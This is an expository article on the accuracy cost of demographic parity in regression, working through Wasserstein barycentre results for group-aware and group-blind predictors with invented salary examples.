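# The accuracy cost of statistical parity in regression, and whether a different representation can avoid it

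## Statistical parity for a numerical prediction, and how its cost is measured

Statistical parity, also called demographic parity, is a requirement from algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated predictions treat different groups of people. A model satisfies it when its predictions have the same distribution in every group defined by a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity. If the model predicts salaries, the share of women with a predicted salary below 40,000 must equal the share of men below it, and the same must hold at every other salary level.

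Statistical parity usually makes predictions less accurate. Where groups differ in the outcome itself, an accurate predictor reproduces the difference, which parity forbids. Wang, Zhang and Wong (2026), in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*, call the exact requirement potentially too restrictive for this reason. The cost of parity is the accuracy that even the best possible predictor loses by meeting it. Researchers call a predictor "fair" if it satisfies parity exactly, whether or not parity is the right aim in hiring, lending or sentencing.

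Regression predicts a number, and classification predicts a category, such as hire or reject. Numerical predictions matter because people often make the final decision themselves, using a score. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, give first-year college grades and the risk of loan default as examples, and note that practitioners often resist tools that recommend a yes or a no because such tools limit their autonomy.

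### The regression function and the noise around it

X denotes a person's features (a CV, say), S the protected attribute and Y the outcome. The share of people in group s is p_s. A predictor g turns the inputs into a number, and its mean squared error is E[(Y − g)²], the population average of the squared gap between outcome and prediction.

The predictor with the smallest mean squared error is the regression function, f*(x,s) = E[Y | X=x, S=s], which gives each person the average outcome among people with the same inputs. The online textbook chapter *Classification* compares it to a statistical lookup table, where each row gives the average for one set of features. Its error is not zero, since people with identical inputs still have different outcomes. Suppose two applicants have the same CV and belong to the same group, but one earns 42 and the other 58 (in thousands). The regression function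 predicts 50 for both, so each squared error is 64. Predicting 53 for both gives squared errors of 121 and 25, which average 73. The increase of 9 is the square of the distance from 50 to 53.

The same split holds for any predictor:

E[(Y − g)²] = E[(Y − f*)²] + E[(f* − g)²]

The first term on the right is noise, the variation that the inputs cannot explain. The second is the mean squared distance from g to the regression function f*. There is no cross term because, among people with the same inputs, f* − g is constant and Y − f* averages to zero. Parity constrains g but does not affect the noise, so the most accurate fair predictor is the one closest to f*. This split depends on using squared error. *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers other measures, such as absolute error, for which the best fair predictor often has no closed form.

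*Fair Regression with Wasserstein Barycenters* (Chzhen, Denis and colleagues, 2020) and *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (Divol and Gaucher, 2024) both use market salaries to illustrate the problem. The figures below are invented. Group A makes up 70% of the applicants and group B 30%. The regression function's predicted salary is normally distributed in both groups, with mean 50 and standard deviation 10 in group A and mean 40 and standard deviation 8 in group B. The noise variance is 64 in both groups, so even the best predictor is typically off by about 8. The overall mean is 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47. Predicted salaries have a total variance of 110.2, of which 89.2 lies within the groups and 21 comes from the gap between their means. Adding the noise variance gives a variance of 174.2 for actual salaries.

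### Parity and its near relatives

A predictor g satisfies parity if its output is independent of S. For a numerical prediction, this means that P(g ≤ t | S=s) is the same for every group s and every t. The regression function in the salary example violates this badly, since it predicts a salary above 50 for half of group A and 10.6% of group B.

Statistical parity is most commonly confused with a weaker condition, equal group means. For example, if the predictions are 30, 40, 60 and 70 in one group and 45, 48, 52 and 55 in another, both groups average 50 but their distributions differ. *Mean Parity Fair Regression in RKHS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies the equal-means condition and proves that parity implies it, but not the reverse. Requiring equal means reduces accuracy less than requiring full parity, and it suits complaints about averages, such as a pay gap. When the prediction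 can only be yes or no and there are two groups, the two conditions are equivalent, because the share of yeses determines the entire distribution.

Parity at a single cut-off is also weaker than independence of the score from group membership. In the two groups of four, a recruiter who interviews everyone scoring above 50 sees two people from each. If the cut-off rises to 58, the recruiter still sees two from the spread-out group but nobody from the other. Jiang, Pacchiano and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Fair Classification*, point out this dependence on the threshold and use the name "strong demographic parity" for independence of the score itself, which guarantees equal pass rates at every cut-off. Later papers, including *Testing Fairness with Utility Tradeoffs* (2025), have kept the name.

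The difference matters in practice because a familiar US guideline concerns pass rates. Under the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's "four-fifths rule", each group's selection rate must be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the cut-off for the regression function in the salary example is 30, 97.7% of group A and 89.4% of group B pass, a ratio of 0.92, which satisfies the rule. With a cut-off of 50, the same predictions give a ratio of 0.21, which fails it. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) studies an intermediate condition, parity on only the part of the prediction distribution that a threshold marks off, which makes sense if the decisions that matter all happen at one end.

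Equal accuracy across groups neither implies statistical parity nor follows from it. In the salary example, the regression function has a mean squared error of 64 in both group A and group B, yet it violates parity. If everyone instead receives the same prediction, 47, parity holds, but the errors rise to 173 in group A and 177 in group B and are no longer equal. Even a perfect predictor violates parity whenever actual outcomes have different distributions in the groups. Alongside parity, Agarwal and colleagues study an accuracy condition called bounded group loss, which caps the error in each group. They prefer a cap to strict equality because equality can force worse predictions on every group merely to match the group that is hardest to predict.

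Researchers studied these partial conditions before full parity for numerical predictions. The problem began in classification, where *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009) sought an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a binary attribute. Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) extended the problem to linear regression, in what they describe as the first study of its kind. They constrained the mean outcome or the mean residual and tested the method on crime prediction. Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, added adjustable penalties to linear and logistic regression and measured how the error rises with the penalty on six datasets. Their penalties compare people from different groups who had similar outcomes, so a perfect predictor would incur little or no penalty. This makes them a rather different notion from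 parity, although with equal weight on every pair, the group penalty reduces to a penalty on unequal means. Agarwal and colleagues then addressed full independence for general models by rounding predictions to a grid, which turned regression into a constrained classification problem. In 2020, Chzhen and colleagues and, independently, Le Gouic, Loubes and Rigollet, in *Projection to Fairness in Statistical Learning*, derived exactly how much full parity must raise the squared error.

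### Leaving the protected attribute out

Deleting S from the inputs does not produce parity. Suppose that the average salary is 30 plus 2 for each year of experience in both groups. If members of group A have ten years of experience on average and members of group B have five, a predictor that uses only experience predicts average salaries of 50 for A and 40 for B. This difference violates parity.

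Other features can also stand in for S. The *Classification* chapter gives the example of visits to the website Pinterest, which had a small statistical correlation with being female in the United States when the chapter was written. One such feature barely helps predict a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many of them, and together they can predict it accurately. Suppose two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation in the mean of each feature, and the features are normal and independent within groups. The best guess of someone's group is then right 54% of the time with one feature, 84% with 100 features and 98% with 400. If S improves the prediction of Y, a model without S can recover most of that improvement from the substitutes. Stanford MSE 125's *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text, uses ZIP codes to make the same point about race,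 and calls inspecting the feature list the easiest check to carry out and the hardest to defend.

Parity therefore takes deliberate work, and the work can go two ways. A group-aware predictor receives S as an input and can treat a value of 45 differently according to the group it comes from. A group-blind predictor receives only X when someone uses it. Divol and Gaucher give the two practical reasons for accepting the handicap: the law may prohibit direct use of the attribute, or the attribute may simply be unavailable at prediction time. (They call the two settings "awareness" and "unawareness", and describe the direct use of S as disparate treatment.)

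Dropping S from the inputs does not generally give parity, so the designer of a group-blind predictor still needs S in the training data to compare the groups and adjust the predictor until they match. Berk and colleagues' "single model" setting works this way, with one model for everybody and a penalty that uses group membership only during fitting. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) describes a method for when the training records also lack S, which estimates S from other predictors and then removes from every input the part linearly associated with the estimate. Even with the true S in place of the estimate, this equalises only the group means of a linear prediction, so it satisfies the equal-means condition but not, in general, parity.

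The best predictor that doesn't use S is η(x) = E[Y | X=x], the average outcome among people with the same features, whatever their group. Every result about f* has a counterpart for η, including the split of the error into noise and distance. The noise is at least as large as it is for f*, because S may explain some of the variation in Y that X does not.

### Ranks, quantile functions and Wasserstein distance

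The accuracy lost by imposing statistical parity depends on how much the two groups' prediction distributions differ. The useful way to compare the distributions is to match people who have the same rank within their own groups.

A person's within-group rank is the share of their own group whose regression-function value is no higher than theirs. In the salary example, a predicted salary of 60 in group A is one standard deviation above the group's mean, and 84% of the group is at or below it, so the rank is 0.84. The quantile function does the reverse, with Q_s(u) giving the value at rank u in group s. In group B, Q_B(0.84) = 48, so a person in B with a predicted salary of 48 has the same within-group rank as a person in A with 60.

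| Within-group rank | Value in group A | Value in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 24 | 6 |
| 0.16 | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 0.84 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 56 | 14 |

Group B trails at every rank in the table, and by more at the top than at the bottom. A Wasserstein distance condenses such a column of gaps into one number. The version W1 is the average size of the gap over all ranks. W2 squares the gaps, averages them and takes the square root, so large gaps count for more:

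W2² = average over u of (Q_A(u) − Q_B(u))²

For the two groups of four people, matching by rank pairs 30 with 45, 40 with 48, 60 with 52 and 70 with 55. The gaps are 15, 8, 8 and 15. W1 is their average, 11.5, and W2 is the square root of their mean square, 144.5, or about 12.0. The two groups have the same mean, so the equal-means condition misses the difference between them.

In general, W2² is the smallest mean squared distance over all ways of moving the mass of one distribution to form the other. For numbers, matching by rank always achieves this minimum. In the small example, matching 30 with 48 and 40 with 45 instead raises the combined squared distance of the two lowest pairs from 289 to 349. W2² suits this problem because making predictions fair means moving them, and the loss of accuracy is the mean squared distance moved.

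In the salary example, the gap between people z standard deviations above their group's mean is 10 + 2z. Because z averages zero and z² averages one, the average squared gap is 10² + 2² = 104, and W2, its square root, is about 10.2. For any two normal distributions, W2² is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Raising every predicted salary in group B by 10 would remove the 100 that comes from the means but leave the 4 that comes from the unequal spreads.

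Parity between two groups holds exactly when the distance between their prediction distributions is zero. *Mitigating Discrimination in Insurance with Wasserstein Barycenters* (2023) states this as a formal proposition for W2. For scores between 0 and 1, Jiang and colleagues prove that W1 equals the difference in pass rates between the groups, averaged over all cut-offs. W1 can therefore be small even if pass rates differ greatly at one cut-off, as long as the large difference is confined to a narrow range of cut-offs.

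### The cost of parity and its baseline

The cost of parity is the smallest mean squared error among fair predictors minus the smallest among all predictors with the same inputs. For group-aware predictors the noise appears in both terms and cancels, which leaves

cost = the smallest value of E[(f* − g)²] over fair predictors g(X,S).

Le Gouic and colleagues define the accuracy cost of statistical parity as the excess error over E[Y | X,S]. For group-blind predictors, the baseline is η = E[Y | X], and the cost is the smallest value of E[(η − g)²] over fair predictors g(X).

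The measured cost of parity can change completely depending on whether the fair predictor is compared with the best predictor with the same inputs. Suppose that X is a test score with the same distribution in both groups, and that the market pays a member of group A the score plus 10 and a member of group B just the score. With 70% of people in group A, the best group-blind predictor is η(x) = x + 7. It already satisfies parity because the scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the cost for group-blind predictors is zero. Compared with the group-aware regression function f*, however, the same predictor is 3 too low for everyone in A and 7 too high for everyone in B, so its mean squared error is higher by 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 49 = 21. This difference is the value of knowing S, which a ban on using S would remove even without a parity requirement.

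Published figures also use other baselines and group weights. Berk and colleagues' "Price of Fairness" measures how accuracy falls within linear and logistic models as the fairness requirement tightens, so its baseline is the best such model on a given dataset, which may be some distance from the regression function. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A Minimax Framework for Quantifying Risk-Fairness Trade-off in Regression*, measure the distance to f*, but they let the analyst choose the weight of each group. With equal weights, the average error in a small minority counts as much as the average error in the majority, so the result differs from the loss in ordinary mean squared error.

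The cost is never negative, because the fair predictors are a subset of all predictors. A constant prediction always satisfies parity, and the best constant is the overall mean, so the cost cannot exceed the variance of the regression function. In the salary example, the unconstrained group-aware error is 64. Predicting 47 for everyone raises the error to 174.2, a cost of 110.2, and discards all the information in the CVs about individual applicants. The most accurate fair predictor can keep much of that information, since parity does not limit how much predictions vary within a group.

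## The best fair predictor when group membership may be used

If a predictor receives S as an input, the most accurate way to satisfy parity is to rank people within their own group by the regression function and give everyone at the same rank the same prediction. That prediction is the average of the regression function's values at that rank across the groups, weighted by group size. Chzhen and colleagues and Le Gouic and colleagues showed this in 2020 and gave an exact formula for the loss of accuracy.

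In the salary example, someone in group B with a predicted salary of 48 has the same rank within their group as someone in group A with a predicted salary of 60. Group A makes up 70% of the applicants, so the best fair prediction for both people is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 48 = 56.4.

To write the rule as a formula, let F_s(v) be the share of group s whose regression-function value is at most v. A person's within-group rank is then F_s(f*(x,s)), and the best fair predictor is

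g*(x,s) = Σ p_s' Q_s'(F_s(f*(x,s))), with the sum running over all groups s'.

The formula converts the ordinary prediction f*(x,s) to a rank among predictions for the person's own group. It then finds the prediction at that rank in every group and averages these values, weighted by group share.

Let μ_s be the distribution of the regression function's values in group s. The cost of parity is

cost = the smallest value of Σ p_s W2²(μ_s, ν) over all distributions ν.

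The distribution ν that achieves the minimum is the barycentre of the group distributions, and g* has this distribution in every group. A barycentre is the counterpart, for distributions, of the weighted mean of a set of numbers, which is the number with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to them.

Fukuchi (2025), in *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing*, writes the same rule as the regression function followed by a "transport map" for each group, which moves that group's values onto the barycentre. In the salary example, the barycentre is normal with mean 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 40 = 47 and standard deviation 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4. Both maps are straight lines. A predicted salary v becomes 47 + 0.94 (v − 50) in group A and 47 + 1.175 (v − 40) in group B.

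| Within-group rank | Value in group A | Value in group B | Fair prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 | 24 | 28.2 |
| 0.16 | 40 | 32 | 37.6 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 40 | 47.0 |
| 0.84 | 60 | 48 | 56.4 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 56 | 65.8 |

The barycentre differs from the pooled distribution of the two groups because it averages their values at each rank, not the shares of people at each value. If one group's values cluster around 0 and the other's around 10, the pooled distribution has a peak near each of those values, but the barycentre has a single peak in between.

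### Why no fair predictor is more accurate

Because the noise is the same for every predictor, only E[(f* − g)²] matters. This is the average of each group's mean squared distance between g and f*, weighted by p_s.

Take any fair predictor g and let ν be the distribution of its predictions, which parity makes the same in every group. Within group s, g replaces values that follow μ_s with values that follow ν. W2²(μ_s, ν) is the smallest mean squared distance that any such replacement can have, so the distance between g and f* in group s is at least that large. Adding up the groups gives

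E[(f* − g)²] ≥ Σ p_s W2²(μ_s, ν).

This argument, which Le Gouic and colleagues use, doesn't restrict how g works, so g can use the features in any way and can even include a random draw.

When predictions are single numbers, matching them to regression-function values by rank minimizes the total squared distance. Suppose that a < b are two people's regression-function values and c < d are the two predictions they will receive. Giving c to a and d to b, instead of the other way round, changes the total squared distance by −2(b − a)(d − c), which is negative. Any assignment that doesn't follow rank has a pair in the reverse order, and swapping that pair's predictions lowers the total.

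Matching by rank turns each W2² into an average over ranks. If Q is the quantile function of ν, the lower bound is the average over u of

Σ p_s (Q_s(u) − Q(u))².

We can now choose Q(u) separately at each rank u. The best choice is the weighted mean of the groups' values at that rank, Q̄(u) = Σ p_s Q_s(u). Each Q_s is non-decreasing in u, so Q̄ is too, which makes it a valid quantile function. It is the quantile function of the barycentre, and any fair predictor raises the mean squared error by at least the average over u of Σ p_s (Q_s(u) − Q̄(u))².

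The last step is to find a predictor that reaches this bound. Let U be a person's within-group rank. If there are no ties, U is uniform between 0 and 1 in every group, so 10% of group A has a rank of at most 0.1, as does 10% of group B, and likewise for every other share. U is therefore independent of S, and so is Q̄(U), which is g*. For someone in group s at rank U, g* changes the value from Q_s(U) to Q̄(U), so the mean squared distance equals the lower bound.

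g* is also the ordinary regression function for a model whose only input is the within-group rank U, which is another way to see why it is the right answer. Because U is independent of S, each group s makes up a share p_s of the people at any rank u, and its members at that rank have an average outcome of Q_s(u). The average outcome of everyone at rank u is therefore Q̄(u).

### The cost with two groups

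With two groups the cost has a simple form. Let D(u) = Q_1(u) − Q_2(u) be the gap at rank u. The fair value lies between the two groups' values, at a distance of p_2 D(u) from group 1's value and p_1 D(u) from group 2's. The weighted sum of squared distances at rank u is

p_1 p_2² D(u)² + p_2 p_1² D(u)² = p_1 p_2 D(u)²,

because p_1 + p_2 = 1. Averaging over ranks gives

cost = p_1 · p_2 · W2²(μ_1, μ_2).

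In the salary example, W2² is 104, so requiring statistical parity raises the mean squared error by 0.7 × 0.3 × 104 = 21.84, from the noise variance of 64 to 85.84. The regression function explains 63% of the variance in actual salaries, and the best fair predictor explains 51%.

The accuracy cost also equals the variance of f* minus the variance of the best fair predictor g*, here 110.2 − 9.4² = 21.84. This is because g* removes only the variation between groups at each rank.

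An identity from Wang and colleagues shows how much worse other fair predictors are. If each group's quantile function is replaced with a new one, the squared distance between the new and original functions is the sum of two terms. The first measures the change in the weighted average of the two groups' functions, and the second, which is multiplied by p_1 p_2, measures the change in the gap between them. Parity requires the gap to be zero, so the second term is p_1 p_2 W2² for every fair predictor. Any change in the weighted average adds to the distance.

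For example, an employer could leave group A's predictions unchanged and raise group B's to match group A's distribution, so that the person in B with a prediction of 48 receives 60. This satisfies parity but increases the mean squared error by 0.3 × 104 = 31.2. Lowering group A's predictions to match group B's distribution instead increases it by 0.7 × 104 = 72.8.

The product p_1 p_2 is largest when the groups are equally large. With the same salary distributions and a 50:50 split, parity would raise the mean squared error by at least 26. If group B made up only 1% of applicants, the minimum increase would be about 1.03, although each member of B would move almost the whole distance to group A's value. By the same algebra, the minimum increase for more than two groups is the sum of p_s p_t W2²(μ_s, μ_t) over all pairs of groups. Three equally large groups with average predictions of 50,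 40 and 30 and otherwise identical distributions have squared distances of 100, 100 and 400, so the minimum increase is 600/9, or about 66.7.

The lower bound also applies to conditions other than full parity. Le Gouic and colleagues prove it for any class of predictors, and show that it is exact when whether a predictor belongs to the class depends only on the distribution of its predictions in each group. Examples of such conditions are a cap on how much the group means may vary and a limit on the ratio between two groups' selection rates. In the salary example, requiring exactly equal means raises the mean squared error by at least 0.21 × 100 = 21. An employer achieves this minimum by lowering every prediction in group A by 3 and raising every prediction in group B by 7. Full parity adds another 0.84 because the spreads must also match.

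### Order within groups and between them

The best fair predictor never reverses the order of two people in the same group. If f* is higher for one of them, their ranks are in the same order, and g* does not reverse that order because Q̄ is non-decreasing. Chzhen and Schreuder note that the best partially fair predictors in their framework also have this property, and that earlier work on classification called it "rational ordering". An employer filling the places reserved for one group would therefore pick the same people with g* as with f*.

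The order of applicants from different groups does change. An applicant in group A with a predicted salary of 55 is half a standard deviation above the group's mean, so the fair prediction is 47 + 0.5 × 9.4 = 51.7. The applicant in group B with a predicted salary of 48 receives a higher fair prediction, 56.4. People in different groups with the same regression-function value also receive different fair predictions. A predicted salary of 50 is the median in group A and becomes 47, but in group B it is 1.25 standard deviations above the mean and becomes 58.75.

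The overall average prediction stays the same, because the mean of the barycentre is the weighted mean of the group means. If the predictions were actual salaries, the employer's total payroll would not change. Chzhen and colleagues take one person from each group at the same rank and calculate the increase in their combined salary. In the example, the pair at rank 0.84 earns 60 + 48 = 108 before the change and 2 × 56.4 = 112.8 after it, an increase of 4.8. The total payroll still stays the same because the groups differ in size. There are seven applicants from group A for every three from group B, and ten applicants at this rank in that ratio earn 7 × 60 + 3 × 48 = 564 before and 10 × 56.4 = 564 after.

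The average prediction stays constant only if the weights in the formula are the population shares. Chzhen and Schreuder's adjustable weights move the common distribution. Equal weights, for instance, would lower the average prediction from 47 to 45 and give the common distribution a standard deviation of 9.

### Ties and randomised predictions

The formula for g* assumes that the regression function's values have no ties within each group. Chzhen and colleagues require each group's values to have a probability density. Chzhen and Schreuder state the theorem under a weaker condition, that no single value has positive probability in any group and that the variances are finite. Real predictions often violate even the weaker condition. When the inputs are a few categories, many people share the same inputs and so get the same prediction, and a decision tree gives the same output to everyone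 in a leaf.

When regression-function values are tied, the ranks are no longer uniform, and the theorem's formula can give too low an error for predictors without randomness. Suppose there are two equally large groups. Everyone in group 1 has the same CV and a regression-function value of 50. In group 2, half the people have a value of 40 and half have 60. A predictor without randomness must give everyone in group 1 the same prediction, so parity requires it to give everyone in group 2 that prediction as well. The best constant is 50, which adds 0.5 × 100 = 50 to the mean squared error. The theorem's formula gives only 0.25 × 100 = 25, since every value in group 2 is 10 away from the value in group 1.

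Randomisation removes the difference. The randomised rank of a value is the share of the group strictly below it, plus a random fraction of the share exactly at it. *An analysis of the Rüschendorf transform* (2013) gives the classical result that this rank is uniform for any distribution, even one with ties. Covington and Miller (2026), in *Order invariance of the generalized Rosenblatt transform on standard Borel spaces*, use the same construction to test whether a statistical model fits its data.

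In the example, everyone in group 1 receives a random rank between 0 and 1. The averaged quantile function is 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 40 = 45 for the lower half of the ranks and 55 for the upper half. People in group 2 move from 40 to 45 or from 60 to 55, and each person in group 1 receives 45 or 55 with equal probability. Both groups now have the same distribution. Everyone has moved by 5, so the cost is 25, which matches the formula. Le Gouic and colleagues describe an equivalent randomised predictor for distributions with ties. When estimating the predictor from data, Chzhen and colleagues instead break every tie by adding a tiny random number to each prediction, for example between −0.00001 and 0.00001.

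Randomising makes the predictor more accurate on average, but two people in the same group with identical CVs can receive 45 and 55, and the employer can give no reason for the difference. If the CVs in group 1 differed in some detail unrelated to salary, a predictor could split the group on that detail instead of drawing at random, with the same accuracy. The split would look more like a reason but would be just as arbitrary. If ties involve only a small share of each group, each random draw changes a person's rank only slightly. If there are no ties, randomising cannot help, because the lower bound also applies to randomised predictors.

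Covington and Miller prove that randomised ranks calculated from a reference distribution are uniform only if the values being ranked follow that distribution. If an employer ranks this year's applicants against last year's and the distribution of one group's predictions has shifted, that group's ranks are no longer uniform and parity generally fails.

### Losses other than squared error

Squared error suits predictions of an average, but a bank may want an accurate probability of default, and an employer may care about the typical size of an error. Feng and colleagues showed in 2026 that, under certain conditions, the best fair predictor for many other losses still converts f* to a within-group rank and gives everyone at that rank the same value. Only the way it combines the groups' values changes.

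Let C(z,q) be the expected loss from predicting q for people whose score f*(X,S) is z. For squared error, C(z,q) is (z − q)² plus the noise variance. The conditions are:

- A single score f*(X,S) contains everything that the inputs reveal about Y. People with the same score must have the same distribution of outcomes, and not merely the same average.
- The scores have no ties within either group, and C is continuous.
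- The cross-derivative ∂²C/∂z∂q is negative everywhere.

The condition on the cross-derivative makes it optimal to match by rank. For scores a < b and predictions c < d, matching in order instead of crosswise changes the total expected loss by the integral of the cross-derivative over the rectangle from a to b and from c to d. If the cross-derivative is negative, matching in order always gives a lower loss. For squared error, the cross-derivative is −2 everywhere, so the integral is −2(b − a)(d − c), as in the proof above.

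The best common prediction at rank u is then the q that minimizes Σ p_s C(Q_s(u), q). For squared error, this is the weighted mean. Feng and colleagues show that the same is true for cross-entropy, the standard loss for predicted probabilities. Suppose 70% of borrowers are in one group, and the default probability at some rank is 20% in that group and 40% in the other. The best fair prediction at that rank is then 26%.

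Counts, such as the number of daily activities a person needs help with, work similarly. Poisson regression, the usual model for counts, has a score equal to the logarithm of the expected count. The best fair score is the logarithm of the weighted mean of the expected counts, not the weighted mean of the scores. With expected counts of 2 and 4 and the same group shares, the fair expected count is 2.6.

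For absolute error, the best common prediction at rank u is the median outcome of everyone at that rank, pooled across groups. In the salary example, outcomes at the median rank are centred on 50 in group A and 40 in group B, with a standard deviation of 8 in each group. The pooled median, found numerically, is about 47.2, close to the 47 that is best for squared error. If the standard deviation were 1, the pooled median would be about 49.4, because nearly all of group A's outcomes would lie above nearly all of group B's and the middle person would belong to A.

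Another way to generalise the theorem is to change how the distance between g and f* is measured, ignoring the outcomes. Le Gouic and colleagues note that similar results hold for other distances. Chzhen and Schreuder derive the best fair predictor when the distance is |f* − g| raised to any power of at least one. With power one, the best value at each rank is the weighted median of the groups' values. In the salary example this is always group A's value, so group A's predictions stay the same and group B's predictions take on A's distribution. If the two groups are equally large, any value between theirs is equally good.

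Under squared error, the fair predictor closest to f* also has the smallest expected error, but this need not hold under absolute error. At the median rank, the fair prediction closest to f* is 50, while the one with the smallest expected absolute error is about 47.2. Feng and colleagues make the same criticism of an earlier method for quantile regression, which predicts, for example, the salary that 75% of similar people do not exceed. The method finds the fair function closest to the unconstrained prediction, but that function generally does not minimise the loss.

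The function C is sometimes unknown. A predicted 75th percentile, for example, gives little information about the rest of the outcome distribution, so it does not determine the expected loss of other predictions. Feng and colleagues avoid needing C by fitting a non-decreasing function of the within-group rank directly to the actual outcomes, using whichever loss is of interest. This generalises the description of g* as the regression function for a model that receives only the rank.

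The single-score condition is the most restrictive one. If a CV affects both the average salary and how uncertain it is, two applicants with the same average can have very different spreads. Describing each person's outcomes then takes two numbers, so a ranking on one number no longer suffices, and Feng and colleagues leave this problem open. Predicting several outcomes at once also requires more than a single ranking, even with squared error. For one outcome and squared error, the condition is unnecessary because the average outcome is enough, as Wang and colleagues point out. In the example, parity would still increase the squared error by 21.84 if salaries were much less predictable for some applicants than for others but the averages stayed the same.

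## The best fair predictor when group membership may not be used

The group-aware rule can give two people with identical features different predictions if they belong to different groups. A group-blind predictor uses only X, so it gives everyone with the same CV the same prediction and cannot move one group's predictions separately from the other's. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2024), in *Regression under demographic parity constraints via unlabeled post-processing*, point out that the barycentre argument works only because the predictor receives S. For two groups, Divol and Gaucher instead found the most accurate fair blind predictor by comparing the features that are more common in one group with those more common in the other.

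### Matching the surplus of one group with the surplus of the other

Suppose groups A and B are equally large, and 75% of A and 25% of B have a degree. Pay depends only on the CV. The average salary given the features, η(x), is uniformly distributed from 35 to 45 for applicants without a degree and from 45 to 55 for those with one. Once we know whether someone has a degree, the rest of the CV gives no further information about their group.

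Now take 100 applicants from each group, with 75 degree-holders in A and 25 in B. A blind predictor gives 25 of A's degree-holders the same distribution of predictions as B's 25, and the same holds for 25 applicants without a degree in each group. This leaves 50 degree-holders in A and 50 applicants without a degree in B. The predictor satisfies parity exactly when these two remaining sets receive the same distribution of predictions.

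The same cancellation works for any features. The following quantity measures how strongly a CV x points to one group or the other:

Δ(x) = P(S=A | X=x)/p_A − P(S=B | X=x)/p_B.

Δ is positive if x is more common in A than in B, negative if x is more common in B, and zero if x is equally common in both. A degree-holder in the example is in group A with probability 75%, so Δ = 0.75/0.5 − 0.25/0.5 = 1. For an applicant without a degree, Δ = −1. If a CV occurs only in group A, Δ reaches its maximum, 1/p_A. Applicants with Δ = 0 belong to neither surplus and keep η(x) as their prediction.

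Matching the surpluses moves predictions away from η, and the resulting increase in squared error depends on Δ as well as on η. Write h for a person's η(x) and d for their Δ(x). If a share c of all applicants has the CV x, then x contributes |d|·c to its group's surplus, so one unit of surplus corresponds to 1/|d| units of applicants. Changing their prediction from h to y raises the squared error by (h − y)²/|d| per unit of surplus. This increase is larger for CVs that only weakly indicate the group, because their |d| is small.

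Now pair one unit of A's surplus, with values h1 and d1, with one unit of B's surplus, with values h2 and d2, and give both the prediction y. The combined cost is (h1 − y)²/|d1| + (h2 − y)²/|d2|. It is smallest at

y = (|d2| h1 + |d1| h2) / (|d1| + |d2|),

where it equals

(h1 − h2)² / (|d1| + |d2|).

The cost of parity for blind predictors is the smallest total of these pairing costs over all ways of matching A's surplus with B's. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues, 2026) states Divol and Gaucher's result in this form.

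In the degree example, |d| is 1 for everyone, so the pairing cost is (h1 − h2)²/2 and the best matching follows the order of η. For example, it pairs degree-holders at 45 and 55 with applicants without degrees at 35 and 45, respectively. The gap is always 10, so the pairing cost is 50 per unit of surplus. The surplus is half of each group, which gives a total cost of 25. The fair prediction is the midpoint of each pair, so it is 5 lower for every degree-holder and 5 higher for everyone else. The squared change is therefore 25 for everyone, which matches the total. A constant prediction would have a cost of 33.3.

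### Why there is no explicit formula

The best fair blind predictor depends on a person's features x only through η(x) and Δ(x). For the group-aware predictor, the pairing cost depends only on the gap between the regression-function values, so sorting both groups by those values gives the best matching. In the blind case, the cost has a denominator that varies from pair to pair, so sorting by η can give the wrong matching.

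The table shows an invented example with two equally large groups and only four kinds of CV.

| CV | Share of applicants | Share of its holders in group A | η | Δ | Best fair blind prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 50 | 0.2 | 49.5 |
| 2 | 5% | 95% | 60 | 1.8 | 42 |
| 3 | 45% | 45% | 40 | −0.2 | 42 |
| 4 | 5% | 5% | 45 | −1.8 | 49.5 |

CVs 1 and 2 make up A's surplus, CVs 3 and 4 make up B's, and each contributes 0.09. Matching in order of η pairs CV 1 with CV 3 and CV 2 with CV 4, at a cost of 250 + 62.5 = 312.5 per unit. Pairing CV 1 with CV 4 and CV 2 with CV 3 lowers the cost to 12.5 + 200 = 212.5 per unit. The cost of parity is therefore 0.09 × 212.5 = 19.1, compared with 28.1 for the sorted matching.

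Sorting does badly because CVs 1 and 3 barely indicate the group, so matching them with each other would move the predictions for 90% of applicants by 5 each. The better matching puts most of the adjustment on the rare CVs that clearly reveal the group, so the applicants with the highest expected salary, 60, get the lowest prediction in the table, 42.

Generali Lince and colleagues note that the matching problem has no closed-form solution, so in general it must be solved numerically. Their theorem also requires that, among people with the same nonzero Δ, no single value of η has positive probability. This condition corresponds to the absence of ties in the group-aware case, and it ensures that the best predictor needs no randomisation. Without it, the best predictor may have to randomise, although it does not in the four-CV example. Generali Lince and colleagues leave open the exact solution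 for more than two groups. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan handle several groups approximately, by rounding predictions to a grid.

### The group-aware cost as a special case

Suppose now that X includes S, or that the other features reveal S with certainty. No CV then occurs in both groups, so everyone belongs to a surplus. Everyone in A has Δ = 1/p_A, and everyone in B has Δ = −1/p_B. The denominator of the pairing cost becomes

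1/p_A + 1/p_B = 1/(p_A p_B),

so each pair costs p_A p_B (h1 − h2)². The denominator is now the same for every pair, so matching by rank is best and the total is p_A p_B W2², as in the barycentre theorem. The common prediction for a pair becomes p_A h1 + p_B h2, the weighted average from the group-aware rule. A ban on using S therefore has no effect on accuracy if the remaining features identify everyone's group.

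Most data lie between the extremes. Generali Lince and colleagues point out that an imperfect record of S, such as a guess based on a surname, can be added to X as another feature. If the record is accurate, the result is the group-aware predictor, and if it is uninformative, the predictor does not change.

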